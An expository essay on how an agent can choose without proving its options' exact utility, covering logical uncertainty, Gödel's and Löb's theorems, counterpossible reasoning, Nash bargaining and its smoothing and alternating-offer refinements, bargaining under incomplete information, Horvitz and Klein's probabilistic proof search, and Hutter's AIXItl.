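# Deciding without a proof of exact utility: proof search, uncertainty and bargaining

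## Background: utility, proof and two kinds of uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions. Its standard models assume that the agent has already worked out everything its information implies. Real agents have not, and this causes problems even in very small cases.

A computer program, A, must return either 1 or 2. A second program, U, contains A and computes A's utility, a number that measures how good the result is for A. U takes no input and uses no randomness, and A can read all of its code. Returning 1 gives a utility of 10 if the millionth decimal digit of pi is even and 0 if it is odd. Returning 2 gives 3 if the digit is even and 6 if it is odd. With enough time, A could compute the digit, prove the utility of each action and choose the better one. But it runs out of time first, so it must choose without a proof of either utility.

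In 2010, people discussing agents that choose by searching for proofs asked what such an agent should return when it can't prove the exact utility of its options. One suggestion was that this question would be answered together with a much older one, how two parties should divide the gains from a bargain. Understanding why the two might be connected requires some decision theory, some logic and a little game theory.

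### Expected utility and logical omniscience

An agent that does not know what its actions will bring is usually told to maximise expected utility. It gives each possible outcome o of an action a a probability, multiplies that probability by the outcome's utility u(o), and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

It then takes the action with the highest sum. Suppose a fair coin determines A's payoffs, with heads in place of "even". Action 1 has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and action 2 has ½ × 3 + ½ × 6 = 4.5, so A should return 1.

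The agent's probabilities, or credences, must obey the probability calculus. Every logical truth must therefore get probability 1, and an agent that is more than 99% sure of each of two claims must be more than 98% sure of anything the two together entail. Philosophers call an agent that meets these demands logically omniscient, because it is certain of every logical consequence of what it is certain of.

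Nobody is logically omniscient. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Most people would fail, even though the answer (181 and 457) follows from simpler facts of which they are highly confident, so by the rules of probability they should be confident of the answer too. Chess is another example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White has a winning strategy, or Black has one, or each player can force a draw. Two logically omniscient players who cared only about winning would know which of these is true, so before the first move they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign.

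Humans have this weakness, and a better machine would too. Storing an unrestricted set of credences over just 50 logically independent propositions takes 2^50 − 1 numbers, more than a quadrillion.

According to the textbook, the principle of expected utility specifies which act is rational given particular credences and utilities, but not how to find that act. Finding it is a problem only for agents with limits, because a logically omniscient agent is already certain of whatever its evidence entails. In the opening case, such an agent would know the digit, and therefore whether the choice was between 10 and 3 or between 0 and 6.

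### The coin and the digit

When a coin determines the payoffs, A has empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which facts hold. When the digit determines them, A has logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, also describe it as uncertainty about computations. Their example is the googolth (10^100th) digit of pi. Intuitively, the probability that this digit is odd is one half, although the rules of logic already determine whether it is.

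A could treat the millionth digit like the coin, assign probability ½ to "even", get 5 and 4.5 again and return 1. Perhaps it should, but the calculation is much less well justified here than for the coin. Both results of the coin toss are compatible with everything A knows, whereas only one parity of the digit is compatible with the definition of pi, which A has. A credence of ½ therefore breaks the rule that logical truths get probability 1. It also exposes A to bets that are logically certain to lose, since a bet on the wrong parity could never have won, while a bet on the coin at even odds could go either way. And A can change its credence about the digit just by computing for longer, without observing anything new, but the ordinary rule for revising credences covers only what an agent learns by observation.

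Uncertainty about logic also makes an agent's beliefs about coins and weather less reliable. Bloom and Demski point out that an agent that reasons in the usual Bayesian way must evaluate how probable its evidence is under each hypothesis, which requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. More computing power extends the limit but doesn't remove it. *Embedded Agency* argues that any computable set of beliefs about logic leaves something out, because the tree of implications grows too large for any system meant to contain it.

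Some philosophers have instead tried to relax the standard. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to its own conditions of choice, so that "obvious" logical information becomes available in batches as the agent's attention shifts. This suits a person who knows all the relevant facts but has not yet combined them. It is less clear how much it helps A, whose missing fact is the result of a very long computation and is not obvious at any step.

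### Formal proof and its limits

A machine can check the proofs that A looks for. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference and, by the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, must have a mechanical way to decide whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof in the system. The standard example, Peano arithmetic, has axioms for the successor function ("the next number"), addition and multiplication, along with the principle of induction for every formula of its language. One can use arithmetic to reason about programs by coding the programs and their computations as numbers. A() stands for the action that A returns, and U() for the number that U returns. The claim "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" is then, in coded form, a claim of arithmetic. F ⊢ P means that the system F proves P, and F ⊬ P means that F does not prove P.

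A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Any statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so an inconsistent system would prove both that action 1 has utility 10 and that it has utility 0. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system may still prove false statements. An agent that bases its choice on a proof therefore relies on the system being sound.

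Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted. Such a system can still prove what the digit of pi is, because a long enough calculation always finds it. For other world programs, the proof A needs might not exist at any length, and then extending the deadline would not help.

His second theorem is about consistency itself. If F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, then

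F ⊬ Cons(F)

In words, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Cons(F) abbreviates ¬Prov_F(⌜0 = 1⌝), where Prov_F is the arithmetical formula for "provable in F" and the corner quotes stand for the code number of the formula they enclose. The limit applies only to proofs within F. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936 by means that go beyond it. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observes that a consistency proof from inside would give little reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

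The second theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but unsound, namely Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent too. But the axiom is then false, so an agent that trusted the system's theorems could make mistakes without ever encountering a contradiction.

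Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, settles how much of its own soundness a system can prove. One would like F to prove, for every statement P, that if P is provable in F then P is true. Löb showed that F proves this only in the trivial case where it proves P anyway:

If F ⊢ Prov_F(⌜P⌝) → P, then F ⊢ P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states Löb's theorem as □(□P → P) → □P, where the box means "it is provable that". Peano arithmetic can itself prove this statement. If P is the formula 0 = 1, the condition "if 0 = 1 is provable then 0 = 1" amounts to consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows. Georg Kreisel noted this derivation, according to the entry, and one can also prove Löb's theorem from Gödel's.

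By Löb's theorem, an agent that acts on proofs in F cannot safeguard itself by proving in F that whatever F proves is true. The theorem also applies to proofs about the agent's own output. Suppose F proves the conditional "if there is a proof in F that A returns 1, then A returns 1". Then F also proves that A returns 1. A program whose behaviour depends on what it can prove about itself may satisfy such a conditional simply because of how its author wrote it.

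### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose A runs out of time and returns 2, and we ask whether it would have done better by returning 1. People often make such comparisons in everyday choices, but they are hard even to state for a deterministic program. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) write in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a deterministic procedure will select exactly one action, so the question of what "would happen" if it selected another seems ill-defined. Given the code, "A() = 1" is false in the same way that "0 = 1" is false. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" and "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" are both true, and A can't use either to evaluate action 1.

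People reason fairly easily about impossible suppositions, which philosophers call counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that internet cryptography would collapse if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. This claim would still seem sensible after someone had proved that P and NP differ. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that was suitable for decision theory.

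Causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the academic standard, avoids this difficulty. In Judea Pearl's formalisation, one draws a graph of causes and effects in which the agent's action is a single node. One then cuts the links leading into that node, sets it to the action under consideration and traces the consequences. No contradiction arises, because the action no longer follows from the agent's code. But everything the action does not cause stays as it was, which gives odd results in some problems.

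In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose the players are two copies of the same deterministic program. A causal reasoner assigns the other player the same probability p of cooperating whichever move the reasoner makes. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defection is better by 1 whatever p is. But one can argue that copies of one program make the same move, so each gets either 2 or 1, and 2 is better. Many decision theorists still favor defection in this case. Soares and Fallenstein favor cooperation, arguing that the two moves are logically connected although neither causes the other.

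The argument also works when the other player is an imperfect predictor rather than a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against its programmers, who predict its move with 90% accuracy. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, the agent's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting.

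Newcomb's problem poses a similar conflict for a single agent. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes, a transparent one holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque one. The opaque box holds 1,000,000 dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so causal reasoning favours taking both boxes for the extra 1,000 dollars. But when the predictor is right, an agent who takes both gets 1,000 dollars, while one who takes only the opaque box gets 1,000,000. When the agent and predictor are programs, U can predict A's choice by running A's code once to fill the box and again to make the choice, because both runs return the same answer.

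### Dividing ten dollars

The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. In a bargaining problem, there are many agreements that both parties prefer to no agreement, but they rank those agreements differently. For example, two people may share 10 dollars if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. Both prefer any division that gives each of them something to getting nothing, but a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other.

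John Nash gave the bargaining problem its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) restates it as a set S of points in the plane and a disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) in S. Each point of S is a pair of utilities, one for each player, that some feasible agreement would bring, and d is the pair they get if talks fail. The set is compact, which means, among other things, that utilities are bounded. It is also convex, which fits the idea that players can agree to draw lots between two agreements.

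Nash's solution is the agreement that makes the following product as large as possible, among those that leave neither player worse off than at d:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

This is the Nash product, in which each factor is one player's gain over disagreement. If each player's utility equals the dollars they receive, and both get nothing without a deal, then giving the first player x dollars and the second 10 − x yields the product x(10 − x), which is largest at x = 5.

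The formula is more useful when the parties differ, since an even split is fairly obvious without it. If the second person is risk-averse and values an amount of money by its square root, the product is x√(10 − x), and the first person's share rises to about 6.67 dollars.

Nash derived the product from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. No other feasible agreement should be better for both players. Players in symmetrical positions should get the same. Rescaling either player's utility should not change which agreement is selected, and neither should removing agreements that were not selected. Only the Nash product satisfies all of these conditions. Roth showed that the same result follows if the first condition is replaced by an axiom of individual rationality, which concerns only how each player fares against the status quo.

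The outcome depends a good deal on the disagreement point. Suppose the first person will have 2 dollars even if the talks fail, and both people again value money dollar for dollar. The product becomes (x − 2)(10 − x), and the first person's share rises from 5 dollars to 6. Each side therefore has a reason to improve its own fallback before the talks begin, or to damage the other's.

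## 1953 to 1991: using uncertainty to settle bargaining

Nash's axioms of 1950 pick out one agreement, but they don't explain how two self-interested people would reach it. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, modelled the negotiation as a game. The game had too many solutions, and he removed all but one by making the players slightly unsure of what they could jointly have. Later work found that uncertainty doesn't always narrow the solutions to one, and that it can prevent deals that both sides want.

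### The demand game

Two people can share 10 dollars. The first demands x dollars and the second demands y, without seeing each other's demands. If x + y is 10 or less, each gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. A pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own demand.

The pair (5, 5) is an equilibrium, because a player who demanded more would break the deal and one who demanded less would get less. So is every other pair that adds up to exactly 10, such as (7, 3) or (9.99, 0.01). Even (10, 10) is an equilibrium, since a player who faces a demand of 10 gets nothing whatever they do. The players can also randomise. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) mentions an equilibrium in which both choose at random between demanding 30% and 70% of the total, here 3 or 7 dollars. A demand of 3 always succeeds, while a demand of 7 succeeds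 only against a demand of 3, so each player is indifferent between them if the other demands 3 with probability 3/7. Both then demand 7, and get nothing, with probability 16/49.

Nash called this non-uniqueness of equilibria "troublesome". More computing power would not remove it, because even a logically omniscient player who could list every equilibrium would not know what to demand. Each player's best demand depends on what the other demands, so both face the same problem.

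### Blurring the limit

To remedy this, Nash supposed that the players don't know exactly which demands are compatible. Let p(x, y) be the probability that both players assign to the demands x and y being compatible. In the original game, p drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the total passes 10. Nash made p fall continuously, looked for the equilibria of this "smoothed" game, and then let the band of uncertain demands shrink towards zero.

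Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, state the conditions on p, the probability that a pair of demands succeeds. It is 0 for demands that are not feasible, and 1 for feasible demands more than a small distance ε from the efficient edge, where neither player can have more without the other having less. The function p is differentiable, so its graph has no sharp corners. For any given probability, the pairs of demands at least that likely to succeed form a convex set (one without dents).

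If disagreement brings the players d₁ and d₂, the first player's expected utility is

x × p + d₁ × (1 − p)

A player who raises their demand slightly gets the increase if the deal succeeds, which has probability p. But success also becomes less likely, and failure costs the first player x − d₁. At the best demand, these two effects cancel. Writing ∂p/∂x for the rate at which p changes as x rises (a negative number), the conditions for the two players are

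p + (x − d₁) × ∂p/∂x = 0

p + (y − d₂) × ∂p/∂y = 0

Together, the two conditions lead to the Nash product, (x − d₁)(y − d₂). Suppose the first player's demand x rises by a tiny amount h. By the two conditions, the second player's demand y must fall by h(y − d₂)/(x − d₁) to keep p unchanged. The rise in x adds h(y − d₂) to the Nash product and the fall in y subtracts the same amount, so no small swap improves the product. The set of demands that are at least this likely to succeed is convex, so no large swap within it improves the product either. An equilibrium therefore has the largest Nash product in that set.

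In particular, the product of the two demands at equilibrium is at least as large as the product of any pair of demands that is certain to succeed. As ε shrinks, the pairs that are certain to succeed fill almost the whole feasible set, so the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. The result covers only equilibria with some chance of agreement. If both players demand far too much, neither can make agreement possible by lowering only their own demand, so neither has a reason to change it.

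For the 10 dollars, one convenient choice of p is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((x + y − 10)/w))

where w measures how wide the blur is. Demands that total 10 succeed half the time, smaller totals succeed more often and larger ones less often. (This p never quite reaches 0 or 1, but the argument still works.) Its slope in either direction is −p(1 − p)/w and disagreement brings nothing, so the two conditions become

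1 − p = w/x and 1 − p = w/y

In equilibrium, the demands must be equal. If they were unequal, the player with the smaller demand would demand more, because a small increase by either player raises the risk of failure by the same amount and that player has less to lose from failure. With w = 1, each player demands about 4.39 dollars and the deal fails 23% of the time. With w = 0.1, each demands about 4.81 dollars and the deal fails 2% of the time. With w = 0.01, each demands 4.97 dollars.

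### Why the shape of the uncertainty matters

Now suppose the players know only that the sum of money is between 9 and 11 dollars, with every amount equally likely. The probability p is then 1 up to a total of 9 and falls in a straight line to 0 at a total of 11. This seems at least as natural as the previous formula but gives quite a different result.

At (4.5, 4.5), a player who demands one more cent gains at most a cent. The chance of failure rises by half a percentage point, which costs 4.5 × 0.005 dollars, or 2.25 cents, so the player has no reason to demand more. At (7, 2), the same step costs the first player 3.5 cents and the second player exactly 1 cent. Neither gains by changing their demand, so (7, 2) is also an equilibrium, as is every division of 9 dollars that gives each player at least 2. Reducing the uncertainty makes the problem worse because it allows even more unequal divisions.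 If the sum lies between 9.90 and 10.10 dollars, every division of 9.90 that gives each player at least 20 cents is an equilibrium.

The cause is the corner in the graph at a total of 9, where p suddenly starts to fall at its full rate. Nash's argument excludes such corners. When p is smooth, it starts to fall gradually, so the first small increase in demands beyond certain success barely lowers p, and both players make it. They keep raising their demands until both equations above hold. At a corner, the equations become inequalities, which many pairs of demands satisfy.

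Eric van Damme gave a rigorous version of Nash's argument in a monograph whose second edition appeared in 1991. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, restate it. In van Damme's version, feasible demands always succeed, and p falls only beyond the feasible limit. It must fall continuously and be close to zero at any distance greater than ε, but it may have corners. Van Damme proved that the smoothed game always has an equilibrium near the Nash solution for small ε, whatever the shape of p within these rules. He also found one shape for which this is the only equilibrium. For 10 dollars, it is

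p = exp(−((x + y)/10 − 1)²/ε) when x + y is above 10

At ε = 0.01, each player demands about 5.05 dollars.

Van Damme requires p to stay above zero, so a straight-line fall that begins at 10 also fits his rules if it ends in a thin tail. With this shape, (7, 3) is still an equilibrium, as is almost every other division. This is consistent with van Damme's theorems, which show that only the equal split survives every permitted shape of uncertainty. That is a good reason to regard the equal split as more robust than the others, but it does not mean that any small amount of uncertainty will lead two players to it.

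Duman and Trockel argue that the equal split is not special even in this sense. For any number α between 0 and 1, they construct a family of smoothed games that selects the division with the largest value of x^α × y^(1−α). With α = 0.7, the first player gets 7 dollars and the second gets 3. But in their games the two players in effect assign different probabilities to the same event. Where van Damme's players would both give a pair of demands a 50% chance, here the first player gives it 61% and the second 31%. The more confident player demands more. Their result shows that Nash's equal split depends on the players having the same beliefs about p, which Nash assumed rather than derived.

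It was also unclear where the uncertainty would come from. In their textbook *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted Nash's mathematics but, as Duman and Trockel quote them, wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Two people dividing 10 dollars, for example, usually know how much money there is. In *A Bargaining Model Where Parties Make Errors*, Carlsson (1991) proposed a more natural source of uncertainty, which was small random errors in the prices people submit. A buyer and a seller each submit a price, an error changes each price, and they trade if the buyer's altered price is at least as high as the seller's. Carlsson claimed that an equilibrium of this game approaches the Nash solution as the errors shrink.

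Carlsson's proof may be faulty, because Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, argues that its formulas for the players' expected payoffs are wrong. The errors have a maximum size, so the correct formula changes with the distance between the two prices, but Carlsson uses a single formula. Van Essen proves the result for a simpler case, in which the seller has no costs and both errors are uniform between −z and z. Only one equilibrium has any trade, and it approaches an equal split of the gain as z shrinks. If the object is worth 10 dollars to the buyer and z is 1 dollar, the buyer bids about 5.63 dollars and the seller asks about 4.37, so each in effect demands about 4.37 dollars of the gain.

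Uniform errors in both prices leave only one equilibrium with trade, whereas uniform uncertainty about the sum of money left many equilibria. This is because two independent errors are rarely both extreme in the unhelpful direction, so the chance of failure rises slowly at first and the corner disappears. Van Essen gives the example that such errors might arise in an online market whose participants don't know its exact rounding rules or the mistakes in its code.

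The uncertainty can also be about the other player's choice. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, treats each bargainer as solving a one-person decision problem, with a probability distribution over what the other will do. He derives the Nash solution from three axioms about how the bargainers form these beliefs. The weak point of this approach is that the two players' beliefs may be inconsistent with each other, as Rasmusen notes they are in a similar 1979 model by Roth.

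Uncertainty can therefore settle the demand game, but only with extra assumptions about the shape of the uncertainty and the players' beliefs. This gives some support to a remark in the 2010 discussion that people had tried making games fuzzy and it was not enough.

### Offers and counter-offers

The demand game also assumes that both demands are final. In practice, a player who hears "7 dollars or nothing" can reply with another offer and see whether the threat was real. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which the players take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. The game ends when a player accepts an offer, but after a refusal one period passes and the player who refused makes the next offer.

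In this game, a dollar received one period later is worth only δ₁ dollars to the first player and δ₂ to the second, where both discount factors are between 0 and 1. Rubinstein ruled out empty threats by looking for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan is still the best available at every point the game could reach, including points the plan itself would avoid.

Let u be the share of the total that the first player gets when making the offer, and v the share that the second player gets when making the offer. Each player offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless, so

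1 − u = δ₂ × v

1 − v = δ₁ × u

and therefore

u = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first player keeps 5.26 of the 10 dollars and offers 4.74, which the second player accepts at once. If the second player's discount factor is 0.8 instead, the first player keeps 7.14. As the time between offers shrinks toward zero, the advantage of going first disappears and the shares depend only on the discount rates r₁ and r₂, with the first player getting r₂/(r₁ + r₂). A player who discounts the future at 5% a year then gets twice as much as one who discounts it at 10%.

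This solves the problem of too many equilibria without any uncertainty. Binmore and colleagues give a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that there are no other equilibria. Let m be the smallest share that the first player gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when making the offer, and M the largest that the second player gets when making it. The second player will accept anything worth more than δ₂M, so m is at least 1 − δ₂M. The first player can refuse and get at least m a period later, so M is at most 1 − δ₁m. Together these imply that m is at least the u given above, and m can't be larger because the first player gets u in one equilibrium. A similar argument shows that the largest share is also u.

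However, this uniqueness is easily lost. If the players divide one dollar in whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99, any division can result. Shaked also found that with three players who take turns, any division can be an equilibrium when their common discount factor is at least ½.

In 1986, Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky connected this game to Nash's solution by replacing impatience with risk. In their version, the players don't mind waiting, but after each refusal there is a probability q that the talks end for good and leave the players with b₁ and b₂. Let (u₁, u₂) be the agreement when the first player makes the offer and (v₁, v₂) the agreement when the second does. Each player again offers just enough to make the other indifferent to refusing:

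v₁ − b₁ = (1 − q)(u₁ − b₁)

u₂ − b₂ = (1 − q)(v₂ − b₂)

Multiplying the first equation by v₂ − b₂ and the second by u₁ − b₁ makes the right-hand sides equal, so

(u₁ − b₁)(u₂ − b₂) = (v₁ − b₁)(v₂ − b₂)

The two agreements have the same Nash product. If q = 0.1 and both sides get nothing after a breakdown, they are (5.26, 4.74) and (4.74, 5.26). As q shrinks, they move toward each other along the edge of the feasible set and converge on the point with the largest product. Here the uncertainty has an obvious source, such as a rival who might make one side a better offer during the talks.

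The game also clarifies what counts as disagreement. In the earlier example, being sure of 2 dollars raised one player's share from 5 dollars to 6. Binmore and colleagues explain that this is right if the player gets the 2 dollars when some outside event ends the talks. If the player gets them only by choosing to walk away, the equal split of 5 dollars each stands, because leaving with 2 is not a credible threat from someone who expects 5. An option to leave matters only when it is worth more than the player would get by staying, so a player who could leave with 7 dollars gets 7.

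Rasmusen lets the players themselves cause the breakdown. Each chooses a level of toughness, t₁ or t₂. The first player's share of the total is t₁/(t₁ + t₂), and the talks fail with probability (t₁ + t₂)/12. In proportion to the total, the first player's expected payoff is

t₁/(t₁ + t₂) − t₁/12

The only equilibrium is t₁ = t₂ = 3, with an equal split if the talks succeed. They fail half the time, so each player gets a quarter of the total on average. Raising the probability of breakdown to a power k reduces the failure rate to 1/(k + 1) and keeps the equal split. As in Nash's game, the split is equal because the player with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. Rasmusen acknowledges that the link between toughness and a larger share is an assumption.

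### When each side knows something the other does not

In all of these games, the players know the same things, but bargainers often don't. A seller usually knows the lowest price they would accept, and a buyer the highest price they would pay, and neither has any reason to tell the other. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed a game in which both submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at a price between the two.

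Suppose the object costs the seller c dollars and is worth v dollars to the buyer, where c and v are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The price is halfway between the offers. In one equilibrium, both use straight-line rules:

seller's offer = ⅔c + ¼

buyer's offer = ⅔v + 1/12

The seller's rule can be checked from the buyer's offers, which are spread evenly between 1/12 and ¾. If the seller raises an offer s by a cent, the price rises by half a cent if the buyer's offer is still higher, but the seller loses the sale and its profit of s − c if the buyer's offer falls between the old and new values of s. These effects balance when (¾ − s)/2 = s − c, which gives s = ⅔c + ¼. The buyer's rule follows similarly.

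Both sides therefore exaggerate. If the object costs the seller 40 cents and is worth 60 cents to the buyer, the seller asks for 51.7 cents and the buyer offers 48.3. They don't trade, although any price between 40 and 60 cents would have benefited both. Subtracting one rule from the other shows that they trade only if v − c is at least ¼. The average gain, counting cases without trade as zero, is 9/64 of a dollar, or about 14.1 cents. If they traded whenever the object was worth more to the buyer than to the seller, the average gain would be 1/6 of a dollar, or about 16.7 cents. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but lose only about 16% of the possible gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones.

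This kind of uncertainty doesn't select a single equilibrium either. Suppose a seller whose cost is below 50 cents asks for 50 cents, and any other seller asks for 1 dollar. Suppose also that a buyer who values the object at more than 50 cents offers 50 cents, and any other buyer offers nothing. Neither side can gain by changing its rule, so this is an equilibrium too, and it yields an average gain of only 12.5 cents. The same construction works at other prices.

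Better rules would not recover the whole loss. Cramton (1984), in *Two Papers on Sequential Bargaining*, builds on a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983. The theorem covers every procedure that both sides would willingly join and in which each side does best by reporting its cost or value honestly. When the two sides are unsure whether they should trade at all, no such procedure achieves every worthwhile trade. The procedure must discourage the seller from overstating the cost, and in a single round only the risk of losing the deal can do this. When costs and values are uniformly distributed, the average gain from trade under any such procedure is at most 9/64.

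Cramton points out that once the offers in the sealed-offer game are open, each side can work out the other's true cost or value. In the example above, both would then know that a trade was worth 20 cents, but the rules require them to walk away. If they expected to be able to trade anyway, they would have a reason to exaggerate even more in their original offers. Negotiating over several rounds avoids giving up a known gain, since players with little to gain can show it by waiting, but the delay makes the trade worth less. Cramton found that on average the players do best under procedures that sometimes make them give up gains they both know about. They would therefore benefit from binding themselves to such a procedure before either learned their own cost or value.

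## 1995 to 2007: programs that act on proved bounds, and what replaced them

The players in these bargaining models may not know each other's costs, but they always finish their own calculations. A real program, however, may have to act before it has worked out what its options are worth. Between 1995 and 2007, computer scientists described agents that act without an exact utility, using a probability that some claim is true, a proved lower bound, or a proof that one option is better than another. Since 2025, researchers have built systems that use tests in place of proofs.

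### Acting on an unfinished proof

In *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (1995), Horvitz and Klein considered an agent whose best action depends on whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The agent runs a theorem prover to find out, but may have to act before the prover finishes.

The prover assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion false, and writes this as a list of clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, such as "P, or not Q, or R", at least one of which must hold. A path picks one alternative from each clause. A path is closed if it contains both a statement and its negation. Any other path is open and describes a way for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, so if one exists, the conclusion does not follow. If every path is closed, the conclusion follows.

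With n clauses of m alternatives each, there are m^n paths. A contradiction between two early choices closes every path that begins with them, so the prover doesn't have to examine each path separately. It can track the fraction of paths it has ruled out, and the longer it searches without finding an open path, the more likely it is that there is none.

Let w be the claim that the conclusion follows, and p(w) its probability before the search. Let p(S | not w) be the probability that the prover would get through a portion S of the paths without finding an open one if w were false. If w is true, the prover never finds an open path, so Bayes' rule gives

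p(w | S) = p(w) / (p(w) + p(S | not w) × (1 − p(w)))

Horvitz and Klein estimated these quantities from 750 random problems, each with 20 clauses of three alternatives and therefore about 3.5 billion paths. In 30% of the problems every path was closed, so p(w) was 0.3. In the others, the prover had a 20% chance of getting through 40% of the paths without finding an open one. After that much fruitless search, the probability of w is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.68. A heuristic that reordered the alternatives within each clause helped the prover find open paths sooner. The 20% chance fell to 8%, so the same amount of fruitless search raised the probability of w to 0.84.

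The agent can use this probability to choose an action. Suppose the payoffs in the opening case depend on w instead of on a digit of pi. Action 1 then brings 10 if w is true and 0 if not, and action 2 brings 3 if w is true and 6 if not. The two actions have the same expected utility when the probability of w is 6/13, or about 0.46. Before the search, the probability is 0.3, so the agent should return 2, with an expected utility of 5.1. If the prover checks 40% of the paths without finding an open one, the agent should return 1, with an expected utility of 6.8.

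Horvitz and Klein use the same probabilities to decide whether to search at all. An agent that commits to searching 40% of the paths has a 56% chance of finding an open one, in which case it returns 2 and gets 6. Otherwise, it returns 1 and expects 6.8. The average is 6.36, which is 1.26 more than it expects from acting at once, so the search is worthwhile if the agent loses less than 1.26 by delaying. They warn that an agent that looks only one path ahead may stop too early when the benefit of searching appears only after many paths.

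These problems used only four basic statements, so a truth table with 16 rows would have settled each one almost immediately. The method is also hard to extend to claims about programs, which need a richer logic. In that logic, as Horvitz and Klein acknowledge, the number of paths is hard to determine in advance and can grow during the search, so the prover can't reliably calculate what portion it has covered. The method also needs a starting probability, which Horvitz and Klein took from hundreds of similar problems, and an agent facing an unfamiliar claim has no such record.

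### AIXItl: following the highest proved claim

Marcus Hutter's agent AIXItl relies on proved lower bounds. It is a computable version of AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). In each cycle of interaction with an unknown environment, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives a program of n bits the weight 2^−n, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward under these weights. No computer can carry out this calculation. A program can approximate the expected reward from below, but it can never compute how close the approximation is.

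One remedy is to consider only environment programs that are short and fast. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter was not satisfied with this because the resulting agent would match only brute-force planners, which play chess, for example, very badly when limited to a reasonable amount of time. He wanted an agent that could compete with any program that chooses well in limited time, whatever its method.

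AIXItl therefore works with a large set of candidate programs. In each cycle, every candidate outputs an action along with a number, w, which is its claim about the future reward it would bring if it were in control from then on. Let V be the reward that AIXI's weights imply it would really bring on average. Hutter calls a program a valid approximation if, in every cycle and after every possible history,

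w ≤ V

Such a program's estimate of its own reward may be too low but is never too high. AIXItl accepts a candidate only if it finds a proof of this, so a program can't gain control by outputting an enormous estimate.

The designer limits each program to l bits and to t steps per cycle, and each proof to L bits. Before its first action, AIXItl writes out every string of L bits, checks which are proofs that some program is a valid approximation, and keeps those programs that are no longer than l bits. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program takes more than t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its claim to 0. AIXItl then takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, adds the resulting observation and reward to the history, and begins the next cycle.

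Suppose three programs output lower bounds of 4, 5 and 6 on their own value, and their true values are 9, 7 and 6. AIXItl follows the third program, although the first is worth more. It has a proof that its choice is worth at least 6, but no proof that the alternatives are worth less.

AIXItl will find suitable programs if its limits are high enough. A program can approximate the best achievable value from below, so it can run the approximation for a fixed number of steps and output the result as a lower bound. With enough steps, this bound gets arbitrarily close to the best value. A proof can sometimes be faster, because it can establish a high bound without running the slow programs that mostly determine the value.

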